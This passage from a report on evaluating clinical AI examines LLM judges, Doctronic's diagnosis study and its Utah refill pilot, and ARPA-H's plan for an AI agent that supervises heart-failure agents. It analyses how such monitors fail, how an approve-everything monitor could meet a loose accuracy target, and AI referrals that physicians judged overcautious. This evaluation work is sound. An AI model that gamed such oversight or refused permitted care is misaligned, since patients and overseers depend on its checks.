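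Results elsewhere could be quite different. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found that reliability varied a lot with the task, the scoring rubric and the model. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with six clinicians on answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, matched the clinicians on only four of 11 criteria, and most judges did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger relative of AIVA's judge, scored far more leniently than the clinicians, while AIVA's judge was slightly too strict. A hospital therefore has to measure a judge's bias on its own patients.

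The result may also not hold after the judge's model is updated. None of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed tested whether a judge's verdicts stayed stable over time. The timing in the AIVA study is also slightly unclear, because the team reports accessing the judge's model on 30 June but includes exchanges up to 6 August. A hospital should record the exact model and prompt used for every verdict.

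If only the judge changes, Mayo can run the new judge on the same 1,285 exchanges and compare its results with the physicians' existing grades, which would take very little effort. If AIVA changes, physicians have to grade new exchanges, because the new version may make mistakes that don't appear in the old ones.

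## Doctronic: a clinician's diagnosis as the reference

A treating clinician's diagnosis is a convenient reference answer because it is already in the notes. The New York company Doctronic used such diagnoses to test an AI doctor on 500 real visits, and later attached the study to its application to renew prescriptions in Utah. The study measured how often the AI and a clinician agreed, but they can agree on a wrong diagnosis.

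### How the comparison worked

Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025), in *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, examined 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first chatted by text with Doctronic, a system of more than 100 language-model agents, which took a history and wrote a note with a plan and at least four possible diagnoses. A board-certified clinician received this note, saw the patient by video and wrote a second note.

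GPT-4 served as the verifier and compared the two notes:

| What GPT-4 compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Doctronic's first diagnosis with the clinician's | 405 of 500 matched (81%) |
| Doctronic's top four diagnoses with the clinician's | 477 matched (95.4%) |
| The two treatment plans | 496 matched (99.2%) |
| Overall similarity of the notes, from 0 to 10 | 6.1 on average |

Hayat and colleagues say the verifier was blinded to which note was the AI's. The blinding may have achieved little, since a physician who later read the notes could recognise Doctronic's within a few pairs.

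The match rule was loose. It accepted "leg swelling" as a match for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs and kill. It also accepted a complication as a match for the disease that caused it, which the *ROUNDS* benchmark forbids. Treatment plans could match even if they named different drugs or doses, or if only one called for a test first.

In one published pair of notes, a 42-year-old woman had pain in her left flank a week after taking antibiotics for a urinary infection. Doctronic suggested kidney stones or a kidney infection and proposed urine tests, blood tests and a scan. The clinician wrote only "flank pain" and advised ibuprofen and watching for other symptoms. GPT-4, grading Doctronic's answers against the clinician's, marked the first diagnosis and the plan as failures but passed the top four diagnoses, even though the clinician had named no disease.

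### Who reviewed the disagreements

One board-certified physician reviewed the 97 pairs in which, according to the paper, the first diagnoses didn't match. (The 405 matches leave only 95, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

| Physician's conclusion | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Doctronic's note was better | 35 |
| The clinician's note was better | 9 |
| The diagnoses were the same after all | 36 |
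| Impossible to tell | 17 |

The 36 pairs in the third row are false fails. Many arose because the clinician's note was vague, for example "viral infection" where Doctronic had written "viral pharyngitis". Counting all 36 as matches would raise the agreement to about 88%, but this corrects only the verifier's false fails. The paper reports no similar review of the 405 matches, so the number of false passes is unknown. People checked some randomly chosen pairs while the team developed the prompts, but the paper gives no error rate from that check.

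The 35 to 9 result favours Doctronic, but it is the opinion of one physician who knew which notes came from the AI. The physician judged the reasoning in the notes, not whether the diagnoses turned out to be correct. Doctronic's notes also looked more complete because clinicians often wrote "See intake" instead of repeating the history.

Doctronic ran the study itself. All eight authors owned equity in the company, and the paper names no outside funder.

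### Agreement is not accuracy

Clinicians make diagnostic errors too, as the autopsy studies show. Suppose, for illustration, that they were right in 400 of the 500 visits. The 405 matches could then have come from a good AI doctor:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic right | 375 | 50 |
| Doctronic wrong | 25 | 50 (30 with the same wrong diagnosis) |

They could also have come from a much worse one:

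| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic right | 330 | 10 |
| Doctronic wrong | 70 | 90 (75 with the same wrong diagnosis) |

Doctronic and the clinicians agree in 81% of visits in both tables, because 375 + 30 and 330 + 75 both equal 405. Yet Doctronic is right in 85% of visits in the first table and 68% in the second. If clinicians are right in 80% of visits, 81% agreement means Doctronic's accuracy could be anywhere from 61% to 99%.

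The physician's review narrows this range less than it might seem to, because nobody reviewed the visits where Doctronic's diagnosis matched the clinician's. Taken at face value, the review puts Doctronic ahead of the clinicians by 26 visits, or about five percentage points, but it doesn't show how often both were wrong. If one in ten of the 405 shared diagnoses was wrong, about 40 patients had a wrong diagnosis that the study counted in Doctronic's favour.

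The design also made shared errors more likely. The clinicians read Doctronic's note before seeing the patient, and Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn them towards its conclusions. In one published case the clinician's plan begins "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient". If "intake" means Doctronic's note, as seems likely, GPT-4 was comparing Doctronic's plan with one partly based on it. That makes the 99.2% agreement on treatment especially weak evidence of safety. Hayat and colleagues write that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy", but elsewhere conclude that Doctronic can produce an accurate diagnosis and a safe plan "in virtually all cases".

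A disagreement doesn't show which diagnosis was wrong, either. In the same case, a woman had a sore throat, and Doctronic's first diagnosis was a viral infection. The clinician learned that her daughter had just been diagnosed with strep throat, and decided to treat the woman for strep. Doctronic's note doesn't mention the daughter. The reviewing physician could not say which note was better, and without a test result nobody could know which diagnosis was right.

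An AI can often disagree with physicians and still give better advice. Hayat and colleagues cite a study of another company's system, K Health, whose recommendations agreed with physicians' in only 56.8% of 461 visits. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal more often than the physicians' (77.1% against 67.1%).

### What follow-up could settle

A urine culture and a scan could have explained the first patient's flank pain, and a throat swab could have shown whether the second patient had strep or a virus. These results would be much better reference answers than either note, because they don't depend on what the AI told the clinician.

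Return visits and hospital admissions would add information about harm. If the woman with flank pain had gone to an emergency department two days later with a kidney infection, the advice to wait would look like a mistake. The absence of a return visit is weaker evidence, because the most common conditions in the study, sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, often clear up whatever the diagnosis. Patients who get worse may also go to a hospital that doesn't report back to the telehealth company.

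Nobody can now follow up the original 500 patients, because the team removed the information linking the notes to them. A new study would need to follow some of the visits on which the AI and the clinician agreed, not only the disagreements. If tests found no shared errors in 100 such visits, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.6%.

### What Utah permitted

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. Its contract with Doctronic, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), was signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title. The service opened in January 2026.

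To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs. It then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health, and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician. It can renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

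Physician review decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The contract also includes a promise that a language model will judge every patient interaction. This judge has no reference answer to check against, so it is a supervising agent in live use. Doctronic's proposal describes it in one line and sets no maximum error rate. The proposal also makes agreement between Doctronic and the reviewing physicians a benchmark for all three phases, but doesn't specify how much agreement is required.

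### The evidence behind the permission

Doctronic's proposal, which the contract incorporates, cites the 500-visit study as evidence of the "tremendous potential and accuracy" of its model and includes a copy. That copy contains the study's warning about accuracy, but the proposal's summary leaves it out.

It is unclear how much weight the state gave the study. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter defending the pilot, Utah Department of Commerce officials emphasised that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, which had led to many changes. They also pointed to the physician review and the limits on the service.

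Those safeguards are a better reason to allow a trial than the study is. The study tested diagnoses of new complaints, mostly short illnesses, while the pilot requires the AI to judge whether a drug for a chronic condition is still suitable. An AI could recognise influenza reliably and still miss a reason to stop a blood thinner. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

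### The first results

Utah published such data in May 2026, covering the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, and a second physician took a look. In 97% of the cases, at least one of the two approved. For every 1,000 requests, this works out as follows:

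| Doctronic's decision | Physicians' response | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician approves | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician approves | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approves | 22 |
| Refer to a physician | Physician agrees | 193 |
| Refer to a physician | Physician finds it overcautious | 87 |

The 97% figure has the same flaw as the review of disagreements in the 500-visit study. The second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. If two physicians had reviewed every case, and each had independently questioned 9%, both would have approved about 83%.

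All these physicians worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. Utah has since started an independent review. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with one another. This is encouraging, but the physicians judged the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the AI didn't uncover it, the AI and the physician could both approve an unsafe renewal.

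The state recognises this problem. A full health record may contain recent blood tests, a pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug, none of which Surescripts reliably shows. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy nevertheless recommended that Doctronic only encourage, not require, patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, partly because many adults have no regular doctor. The Office argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record matters most. But it also proposed requiring current laboratory results for blood thinners and a common diuretic on the list, which weakens that argument.

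There is little evidence on outcomes. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and said that the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. It also said that the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The lack of reported incidents is reassuring about obvious failures, but a patient who bleeds weeks after a renewal may be treated elsewhere without anyone connecting the bleeding to the renewal.

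### Objections and replies

In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live, and it argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment. The state refused the next day because physicians were still reviewing every decision. Their review addresses the board's objection to phase 1, but not to the later phases.

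John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. The American College of Physicians objected to any prescription renewal that a physician does not review at the time. Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, pointed to the blood thinners on the list, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

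Doctronic's main reply is that delays also harm patients. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. This is a serious argument, but the pilot hasn't yet shown that it prevents any of those deaths. Another complaint is that a patient's own doctor gets no alert about a renewal. Pavelle replied in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company encourages patients to keep seeing their doctors. It also sends the refill data to Surescripts, where connected health record systems can retrieve it.

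The criticism led to changes. The May memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and screening patients on blood thinners for signs of bleeding before each refill. It also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The state's slides list one removed drug and revised liability terms, and officials have set up a working group with the board.

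### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

About seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in phase 1. Fierce Healthcare reported a plan to check 10% of cases in phase 2, but the contract requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients.

The difference matters because of the renewals that neither physician approved. If their rate stayed at 3%, every 10,000 automated renewals would include about 300 of them, and a 10% sample would include only about 30. The rate could also rise. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now refers. Physicians agreed with 69% of those referrals, so a small mistake in the tuning could let through many renewals that need a physician.

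By October, Utah's experiment had grown to include four pilots, Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). That month, Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, still cited the 91% and 97% figures but cautioned that agreement in a review doesn't prove that automated refills prevent harm. Doctronic's original 12-month term ran until 24 October 2026. The contract allows one extension of up to a year, but it is unclear whether the state has granted it.

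## ADVOCATE: a supervising agent that has no reference answer

The US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, is funding a programme called ADVOCATE, which aims to build AI agents that manage heart failure between clinic visits and a separate agent that monitors them. The supervising agent would have to decide whether a recommendation is safe before anyone knows what will happen to the patient. This is far more ambitious than the AI judge that Doctronic promised Utah for every patient conversation and described in one line. ARPA-H has chosen the teams but has published only plans and targets, so the best evidence on whether such supervision works comes from experiments outside the programme.

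### The programme

ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) invited proposals in January. Under the plan, a doctor would prescribe a heart-failure agent to a patient. The agent would read the patient's health record and data from wearable devices, answer questions at any hour, and change some prescriptions by itself. The argument for giving it this much freedom is that specialists are scarce, and nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist.

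ARPA-H later awarded contracts to six teams:

| Task | Team | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-failure agent | Atman Health | A voice interface on top of a decision engine based on clinical evidence |
| Heart-failure agent | Tempus AI | An extension of its patient app, with closer analysis when a patient's health changes |
| Heart-failure agent | Updoc | A chat agent whose every action must pass rules written by clinicians |
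| Supervising agent | Stanford University | A three-stage check that gives a reason for each claim it assesses |
| Trials | Duke University | Tests across five health systems and rural sites |
| Trials | Kaiser Permanente | Deployment across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics |

The programme is due to cost $62.7 million over four years, and ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million of that for the first year. The teams building heart-failure agents must apply for authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 24 months of receiving their contracts. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the agents independently. Under the solicitation, the first evaluation is in month 9 and uses simulated patients. In the second, in month 21, people will use the agents and the evaluators will compare the results with cardiologists' work. ARPA-H can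 drop teams after each evaluation.

In the last phase, the health systems plan to randomly assign patients to the heart-failure agent or to usual care and count hospital admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events. Kaiser also plans to run the agents in shadow mode, on real patients' data but without affecting their care. This would be much better evidence than Utah had when it started its pilot. But if every patient with a heart-failure agent also has the supervising agent, the comparison with usual care can't separate the two agents' effects. A good result could mean that the supervising agent caught many dangerous errors, or that there were few to catch.

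The supervising agent is meant to assess each patient's messages and the heart-failure agent's replies, then let an action proceed or send it to a clinician. If the heart-failure agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervising agent should stop it and switch it to a safe mode. The solicitation's stated goal is to move beyond the present arrangement, in which clinicians approve a model's output before anyone acts on it. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* adds that "more automation is preferred" for both kinds of agent.

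This worries the American Medical Association, as it did in Utah. John Whyte said that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight "raises serious concerns about patient safety", according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, told the same outlet that the supervising agent would be the harder of the two to build.

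ARPA-H requires separate development and training for the two agents, partly to limit sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what it reads. This precaution is sensible but may not be enough, because the programme excludes building a new foundation model. Both agents will therefore start from existing models, which tend to share errors even when different companies built them.

### What the three stages could check

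ARPA-H's announcement describes Stanford's design in one sentence, as a pipeline that would use more computing at each stage, from outlier filtering to rule-based screening to a "deep-research auditing agent". The announcement doesn't explain how the stages connect, so the following example only illustrates what each kind of check can do.

Suppose the heart-failure agent proposes starting a patient on spironolactone, a common heart-failure drug that can raise blood potassium to a dangerous level.

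An outlier filter could compare the prescription with past cases. If the agent wrote 250 mg instead of the usual 25 mg, the filter could stop the order without medical reasoning, because almost no similar patient has received that dose.

Rule-based screening could check the prescription against a protocol and the patient's record. For example, a rule might block spironolactone if the latest potassium result is above a set limit. How much this stage adds depends on what the heart-failure agent already checks. Updoc's agent would have its own clinician-written rules. If Stanford's rules came from the same guidelines, they would catch software faults but few additional medical mistakes.

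The auditing agent could read free text and search for evidence, such as a letter from two years earlier in which another doctor stopped the same drug because the patient's potassium had risen. NIST, the US standards institute, is developing similar tools, in which a model checks an agent's output against trusted documents and records which evidence supports each decision.

None of these sources is a reference answer, and each has its own blind spot:

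| Compared with | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | An unusual drug or dose | A mistake that doctors often make |
| Protocols | A broken rule | A danger that no rule covers |
| The patient's record | A conflict with a test result, an allergy or an earlier decision | Anything nobody recorded |
| Published evidence | A claim that research contradicts | A reason why this patient is an exception |

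If the patient uses a salt substitute made of potassium chloride and nobody has asked about it, the prescription could pass all three stages, because the dose is normal, the last blood test was fine, and the guidelines recommend the drug. A supervising agent would catch this only if it noticed that the heart-failure agent had not asked.

The order of the stages also matters. If the auditing agent sees only what the cheaper stages send on, it can't catch the harmful recommendations they miss. Suppose they send on 80% of the harmful recommendations and the auditing agent catches 95% of those. The whole pipeline then catches 76%, and it would catch only 80% even if the auditing agent were perfect.

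Speed is another constraint. The solicitation calls for the supervising agent to respond within three seconds at first and eventually within one second. A search through years of notes and medical literature will probably take longer, so the deep audit would have to delay the recommendation or run after the patient has received it. A delay of a few minutes seems acceptable for a new prescription, but not for a patient who reports chest pain.

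### Does a second model make advice safer?

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. The team is different from the Wu and colleagues of the chest-pain benchmark. The cases are based on 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and physicians altered the details so that nobody could identify the patients. Each case also has ten variants with changes that shouldn't affect the advice.

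The benchmark measures harm action by action. For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug, for a total of 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians rated each action from 1, meaning that taking it could cause severe harm, to 9, meaning that omitting it could. The team counted an error as severe only if all three physicians had rated it so.

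A grading model then compared each AI system's advice with the rated list, which served as its reference answer. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (weighted kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78). It often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it, so the harm rates may be too high in absolute terms.

Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37%. A supervising agent can therefore cause harm by blocking advice, for example if safe mode leaves a patient waiting until Monday for a clinician.

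The researchers then had models review answers without access to the physicians' ratings. In some tests a model revised its own answer, in others a second model revised the first one's, and in others a final model combined several independent answers. The gains from review depended on a strong model going last, and a badly arranged group of models could do worse than a single model. Reviewing another model's answer beat self-review by 2.6 percentage points, but the choice of final model mattered more.

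For ADVOCATE, this suggests that the supervising agent needs to run on a model at least as capable as the one it monitors, preferably from another developer. But the experiment doesn't measure such an agent's sensitivity or specificity for dangerous answers, because the reviewing models rewrote the advice instead of passing or blocking it.

That difference matters because most of the severe errors were omissions. A reviewer that rewrites an answer can add a missing blood test, while one that only passes or blocks answers has to notice the omission in advice that may otherwise be correct. An outlier filter is especially weak here because an incomplete answer can look ordinary. Rules can help if they require an action, such as a potassium test soon after a patient starts spironolactone.

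#### Tiered Agentic Oversight

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that resembles Stanford's plan more closely. Its three tiers are modelled on referrals from a nurse to a physician and then to a specialist. One model chooses which roles a case needs, and another assigns them to tiers. Each agent then gives a risk rating from low to critical, its confidence, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate the case. The next tier can accept the case or send it back, and a final agent writes the verdict.

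With Gemini 2.5 Pro behind all the agents, the system (TAO) scored as follows. Higher is safer in every row.

| Benchmark | What it measures | TAO | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | Harmlessness of replies to unethical or unsafe requests | 4.85 | 4.81 |
| Medical red teaming | Share of appropriate replies to risky prompts | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 92.0% | 91.3% |
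| Medical triage | Choices that match a specified ethical attribute | 62.0% | 57.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resistance to harmful combinations of text and image | 90.3% | 89.2% |

Except on triage, the leads are within the reported margins of error. The harm measures are also indirect. Gemini 1.5 Flash alone graded the red-teaming replies, and it and GPT-4o both graded MedSafetyBench, so a model from the same family as the tested one helped determine what counted as safe. None of the five benchmarks measures whether the system would catch a wrong drug or a missed test in another agent's advice.

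TAO's experiments on its tiers are more useful. Removing the first-tier agents lowered the MedSafetyBench score more than removing those of any other tier. Putting the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above worked almost as well as using the strongest everywhere, while the reverse order was less safe. Stanford plans to put its cheapest checks first. The two designs are only loosely comparable, because TAO's first tier gives full opinions and an outlier filter doesn't, but TAO's results support the concern that a weak early stage limits the whole pipeline.

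Kim, Jeong and colleagues also found that agents often requested human review when they were highly confident, mostly because they had rated the risk as high or critical. This seems right for a supervising agent, because a model that is 95% confident a prescription is safe still has good reason to call a doctor if an error could kill the patient. In a separate study, doctors' feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, a much larger gain than the tiers produced on any benchmark.

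#### A filter for invented facts

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested a filter in AgentClinic's simulated consultations. The doctor agent was OpenManus, an open-source counterpart of the commercial agent Manus, running on Meta's Llama 4. Reviewers counted two kinds of hallucination: replies the patient never gave and test results the agent never requested. The filter, a second step that also ran on Llama 4, was meant to remove them before they entered the consultation.

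The headline result, that the safeguards dealt with 89.9% of hallucinations, doesn't measure the filter alone. It compares all 1,516 hallucinations the original system produced with the 155 that still got through in the best version. (The paper's separate counts for its two sets of cases add up to 172, not 155.) Better instructions prevented many hallucinations from arising. The best version still produced 986, of which the filter blocked 814, or 83%, compared with 73% in the original version.

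The hallucinations that got through affected the reasoning in about 35% of the best version's cases. A filter can stop most errors and still leave many patients exposed, because one consultation can contain several. With an average of 2.4 hallucinations per case and an 83% chance of blocking each, about 0.4 per case would remain.

This should have been an easy check, since the filter could compare each claim with what the patient had said and which tests the agent had ordered. Judging whether a treatment is wise is harder. However, diagnostic accuracy was about the same in cases with and without an unblocked hallucination, so the number of unblocked hallucinations isn't a direct measure of harm.

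On the exam-based cases, the best version used 168,957 tokens (units of text) per case, compared with 14,576 for Llama 4 alone, and took 69 seconds instead of 32. Its accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 51.4% for Llama 4 alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The whole system, including its web searches, used the extra tokens and time, so the filter accounts for at most that much.

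#### More agents are not automatically better

Adding agents can make results worse. *AgentRx* (Al Jorf and Shamout, 2026) compared single agents with simple multi-agent systems at predicting patients' outcomes from hospital records, images and notes. The single agents predicted better, and their stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. A supervising agent needs accurate probabilities because it raises an alarm when its estimate of the risk is above a threshold.

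*Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (2026) found the opposite under heavy workloads. With 80 tasks in a batch, a group of agents that divided up the work got 65.3% right, compared with 16.6% for a single agent. The two results are compatible because splitting a long list of separate tasks keeps each one manageable, while splitting one patient's data may leave no agent with the full picture. A supervising agent for thousands of patients would have to handle a heavy workload and still keep each patient's data together.

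Multi-agent systems also tend to use more computing than the single models they are compared with. *AI Consilium* (2026) argues that a fair test must give both the same amount, or a gain from extra computing will look like a gain from discussion. A developer who wants to justify a supervising agent should compare it with a heart-failure agent that uses the same amount of computing to check its own work.

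### How many alarms staff would have to read

Suppose heart-failure agents make 10,000 recommendations in a month and 3% are harmful, which is the solicitation's ceiling for serious errors before the final phase. Suppose also that the supervising agent flags 95% of harmful recommendations (its sensitivity) and lets 95% of safe ones proceed (its specificity).

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
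| Flagged for a clinician | 285 | 485 | 770 |
| Allowed to proceed | 15 | 9,215 | 9,230 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The supervising agent catches 285 harmful recommendations and misses 15. It raises 770 alarms, of which 485 (63%) are false. At five minutes each, the alarms take staff about 64 hours to read, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000 recommendations. For a hospital that could never read them all, this may be the only practical form of review.

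The balance depends heavily on how often the heart-failure agents are wrong:

| Harmful recommendations | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 19 | 1 | 499 | 4% |
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| 3% | 285 | 15 | 485 | 37% |
| 10% | 950 | 50 | 450 | 68% |

The last row is plausible. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbots' replies to real patients' questions unsafe. In the first row, the heart-failure agents are very good, but staff would still read about 26 false alarms for each real one. They might reasonably start to dismiss alarms without much thought, when the remaining errors are hardest to spot.

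An alarm protects patients only if staff act on it. If they act on nine in ten of the real alarms in the 3% example, about 256 harmful recommendations are stopped and 44 reach patients, almost three times as many as the supervising agent missed. NOHARM's randomised study gives some reason to expect that staff will dismiss some real alarms, because physicians given access to GPT-5.4 often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

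A hospital could set the supervising agent to flag recommendations more readily. If this raised its sensitivity to 99% and lowered its specificity to 80%, it would miss only three harmful recommendations but raise 1,940 false alarms. That is about 121 more false alarms for each of the 12 additional harmful recommendations it would catch. This may be worthwhile for a drug that can stop the heart but a waste of time for advice on diet, so the threshold should vary with the possible harm.

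Models can easily end up at the cautious extreme. In *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026), one small model predicted which hospital patients would die with a sensitivity of 94.7% and a specificity of 23.7%. A supervising agent with those error rates would catch 284 of the 300 harmful recommendations, almost as many as the agent in the main example, so the two would look about equally good on sensitivity alone. But this one would also raise about 7,400 false alarms.

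#### A target that a useless agent could meet

The solicitation's target for "ability to ascertain accuracy of clinical agent" is above 85% in the first year and above 95% in the second, with no separate targets for sensitivity and specificity. If this means the share of correct verdicts, a supervising agent that approved everything would be right about 97% of the time once serious errors fell to 3%, and would meet the target without stopping any dangerous recommendations. ARPA-H and its evaluator can still define the measure more carefully, and they should separately report the share of severe errors the agent catches.

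The 95% sensitivity in the example is also optimistic if most harmful errors are omissions. Suppose 240 of the 300 are omissions, and the supervising agent catches 70% of those and 95% of the other 60. It then catches 225 and misses 75, five times the 15 it would miss at 95% sensitivity. A test set made mostly of wrong doses and forbidden drugs would not reveal how many omissions the agent misses.

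### Delayed outcomes as references

Most heart-failure decisions eventually produce some evidence of whether they were right. That evidence comes too late to inform the supervising agent's verdict, but a hospital can use it to audit that verdict.

| Recommendation | Later evidence | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Start spironolactone | Potassium and kidney tests | Days to weeks |
| Raise the dose of a diuretic | Weight, symptoms and kidney tests | Days to weeks |
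| Tell a breathless patient to stay at home | An emergency visit and its diagnosis | Hours to days |
| Leave the treatment unchanged | Hospital admission or death | Months |

For this to work, the hospital has to save the information both agents had at the time, the recommendation, the verdict with its reasons, and the exact versions of the models. Stanford's plan to give a reason for each claim would help. If a patient's potassium rises dangerously, an auditor could see whether the supervising agent had checked the latest result, used an old one or checked none.

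A physician's judgement of whether the recommendation was reasonable is a better reference answer than the patient's outcome, because many people with heart failure go into hospital despite excellent care and many recover despite bad advice. To make this judgement, the physician first reads only what was known at the time, without the supervising agent's verdict, and then sees the later results. This limits the hindsight that made benchmark cases easier than real ones. Once physicians have set the reference answers, a verifier could compare thousands of the supervising agent's verdicts with them, as in the benchmarks.

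#### Finding the errors that passed

False alarms are easy to count because staff read the alarms anyway. Missed errors are harder to find because they are hidden among the recommendations that proceeded. In the main example, 15 of these 9,230 recommendations are missed errors, or about one in 600. If physicians reviewed a random 500, they would most likely find one missed error or none. Even if they found none, the whole group could still contain up to about 68, and sensitivity could be as low as 81%.

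The physicians can use patients' outcomes to choose which cases to review. Suppose 2% of patients who received safe advice are admitted to hospital within a month, compared with 40% of those who received harmful advice. If the physicians reviewed every admission that followed an approved recommendation, they would read about 190 cases and find six of the 15 missed errors. A random sample of 190 cases would probably contain none of the missed errors.

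But a review of admissions alone can't give the total, because nobody knows what share of harmed patients will be admitted. It also misses people who die at home or go to a different hospital. A sound audit would therefore use admissions and abnormal tests to find serious missed diagnoses, and a random sample to estimate how many there are. Kaiser is well placed to try this because it insures and treats its members, so it should see more of their later care than a telehealth company does.

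#### Outcomes that never happen

When the supervising agent blocks a prescription, the patient doesn't take the drug, so nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. Patient outcomes are therefore much more useful for finding errors among approved recommendations than for confirming that an alarm was justified. Physicians have to judge the alarms from the evidence.

Shadow mode is also limited because the patient's own clinician decides on the treatment, so the outcome reflects the clinician's decision and not the agent's. If the agent recommended doubling a drug's dose and the clinician didn't change it, a good outcome doesn't show that doubling it would have been dangerous. Shadow mode is better for questions whose answers don't depend on the treatment, such as whether a breathless patient already had pneumonia.

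The planned randomised studies could fill part of this gap if they also tested the supervising agent separately. For low-risk recommendations, such as exercise advice, a health system could randomise whether staff see an alarm immediately or only in a later review. Withholding alarms about dangerous drugs would be unethical, so evidence on those alarms would have to come from audits and from simulations with planted errors.

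By the time six months of outcomes are in, the developers may also have replaced both models, and the audit would describe a system that no longer exists. As at Mayo, saved cases can test a new supervising agent, but a new heart-failure agent needs new cases. The hospital would also have to reset the alarm threshold, because a score of 7 out of 10 from the old model could mean something quite different from the new one. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which language models acting as judges hardly agreed on absolute scores (0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect), although each model was consistent with itself.

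## What regulators and medical bodies require of automated checks

No US federal rule covers one AI agent supervising another. In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the main US physicians' organisation, released the nearest equivalent, a non-binding framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Medical device law in the US, the EU and Britain applies to an automated check only if the check counts as a medical device or as part of one, and many don't.

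### The AMA's four questions

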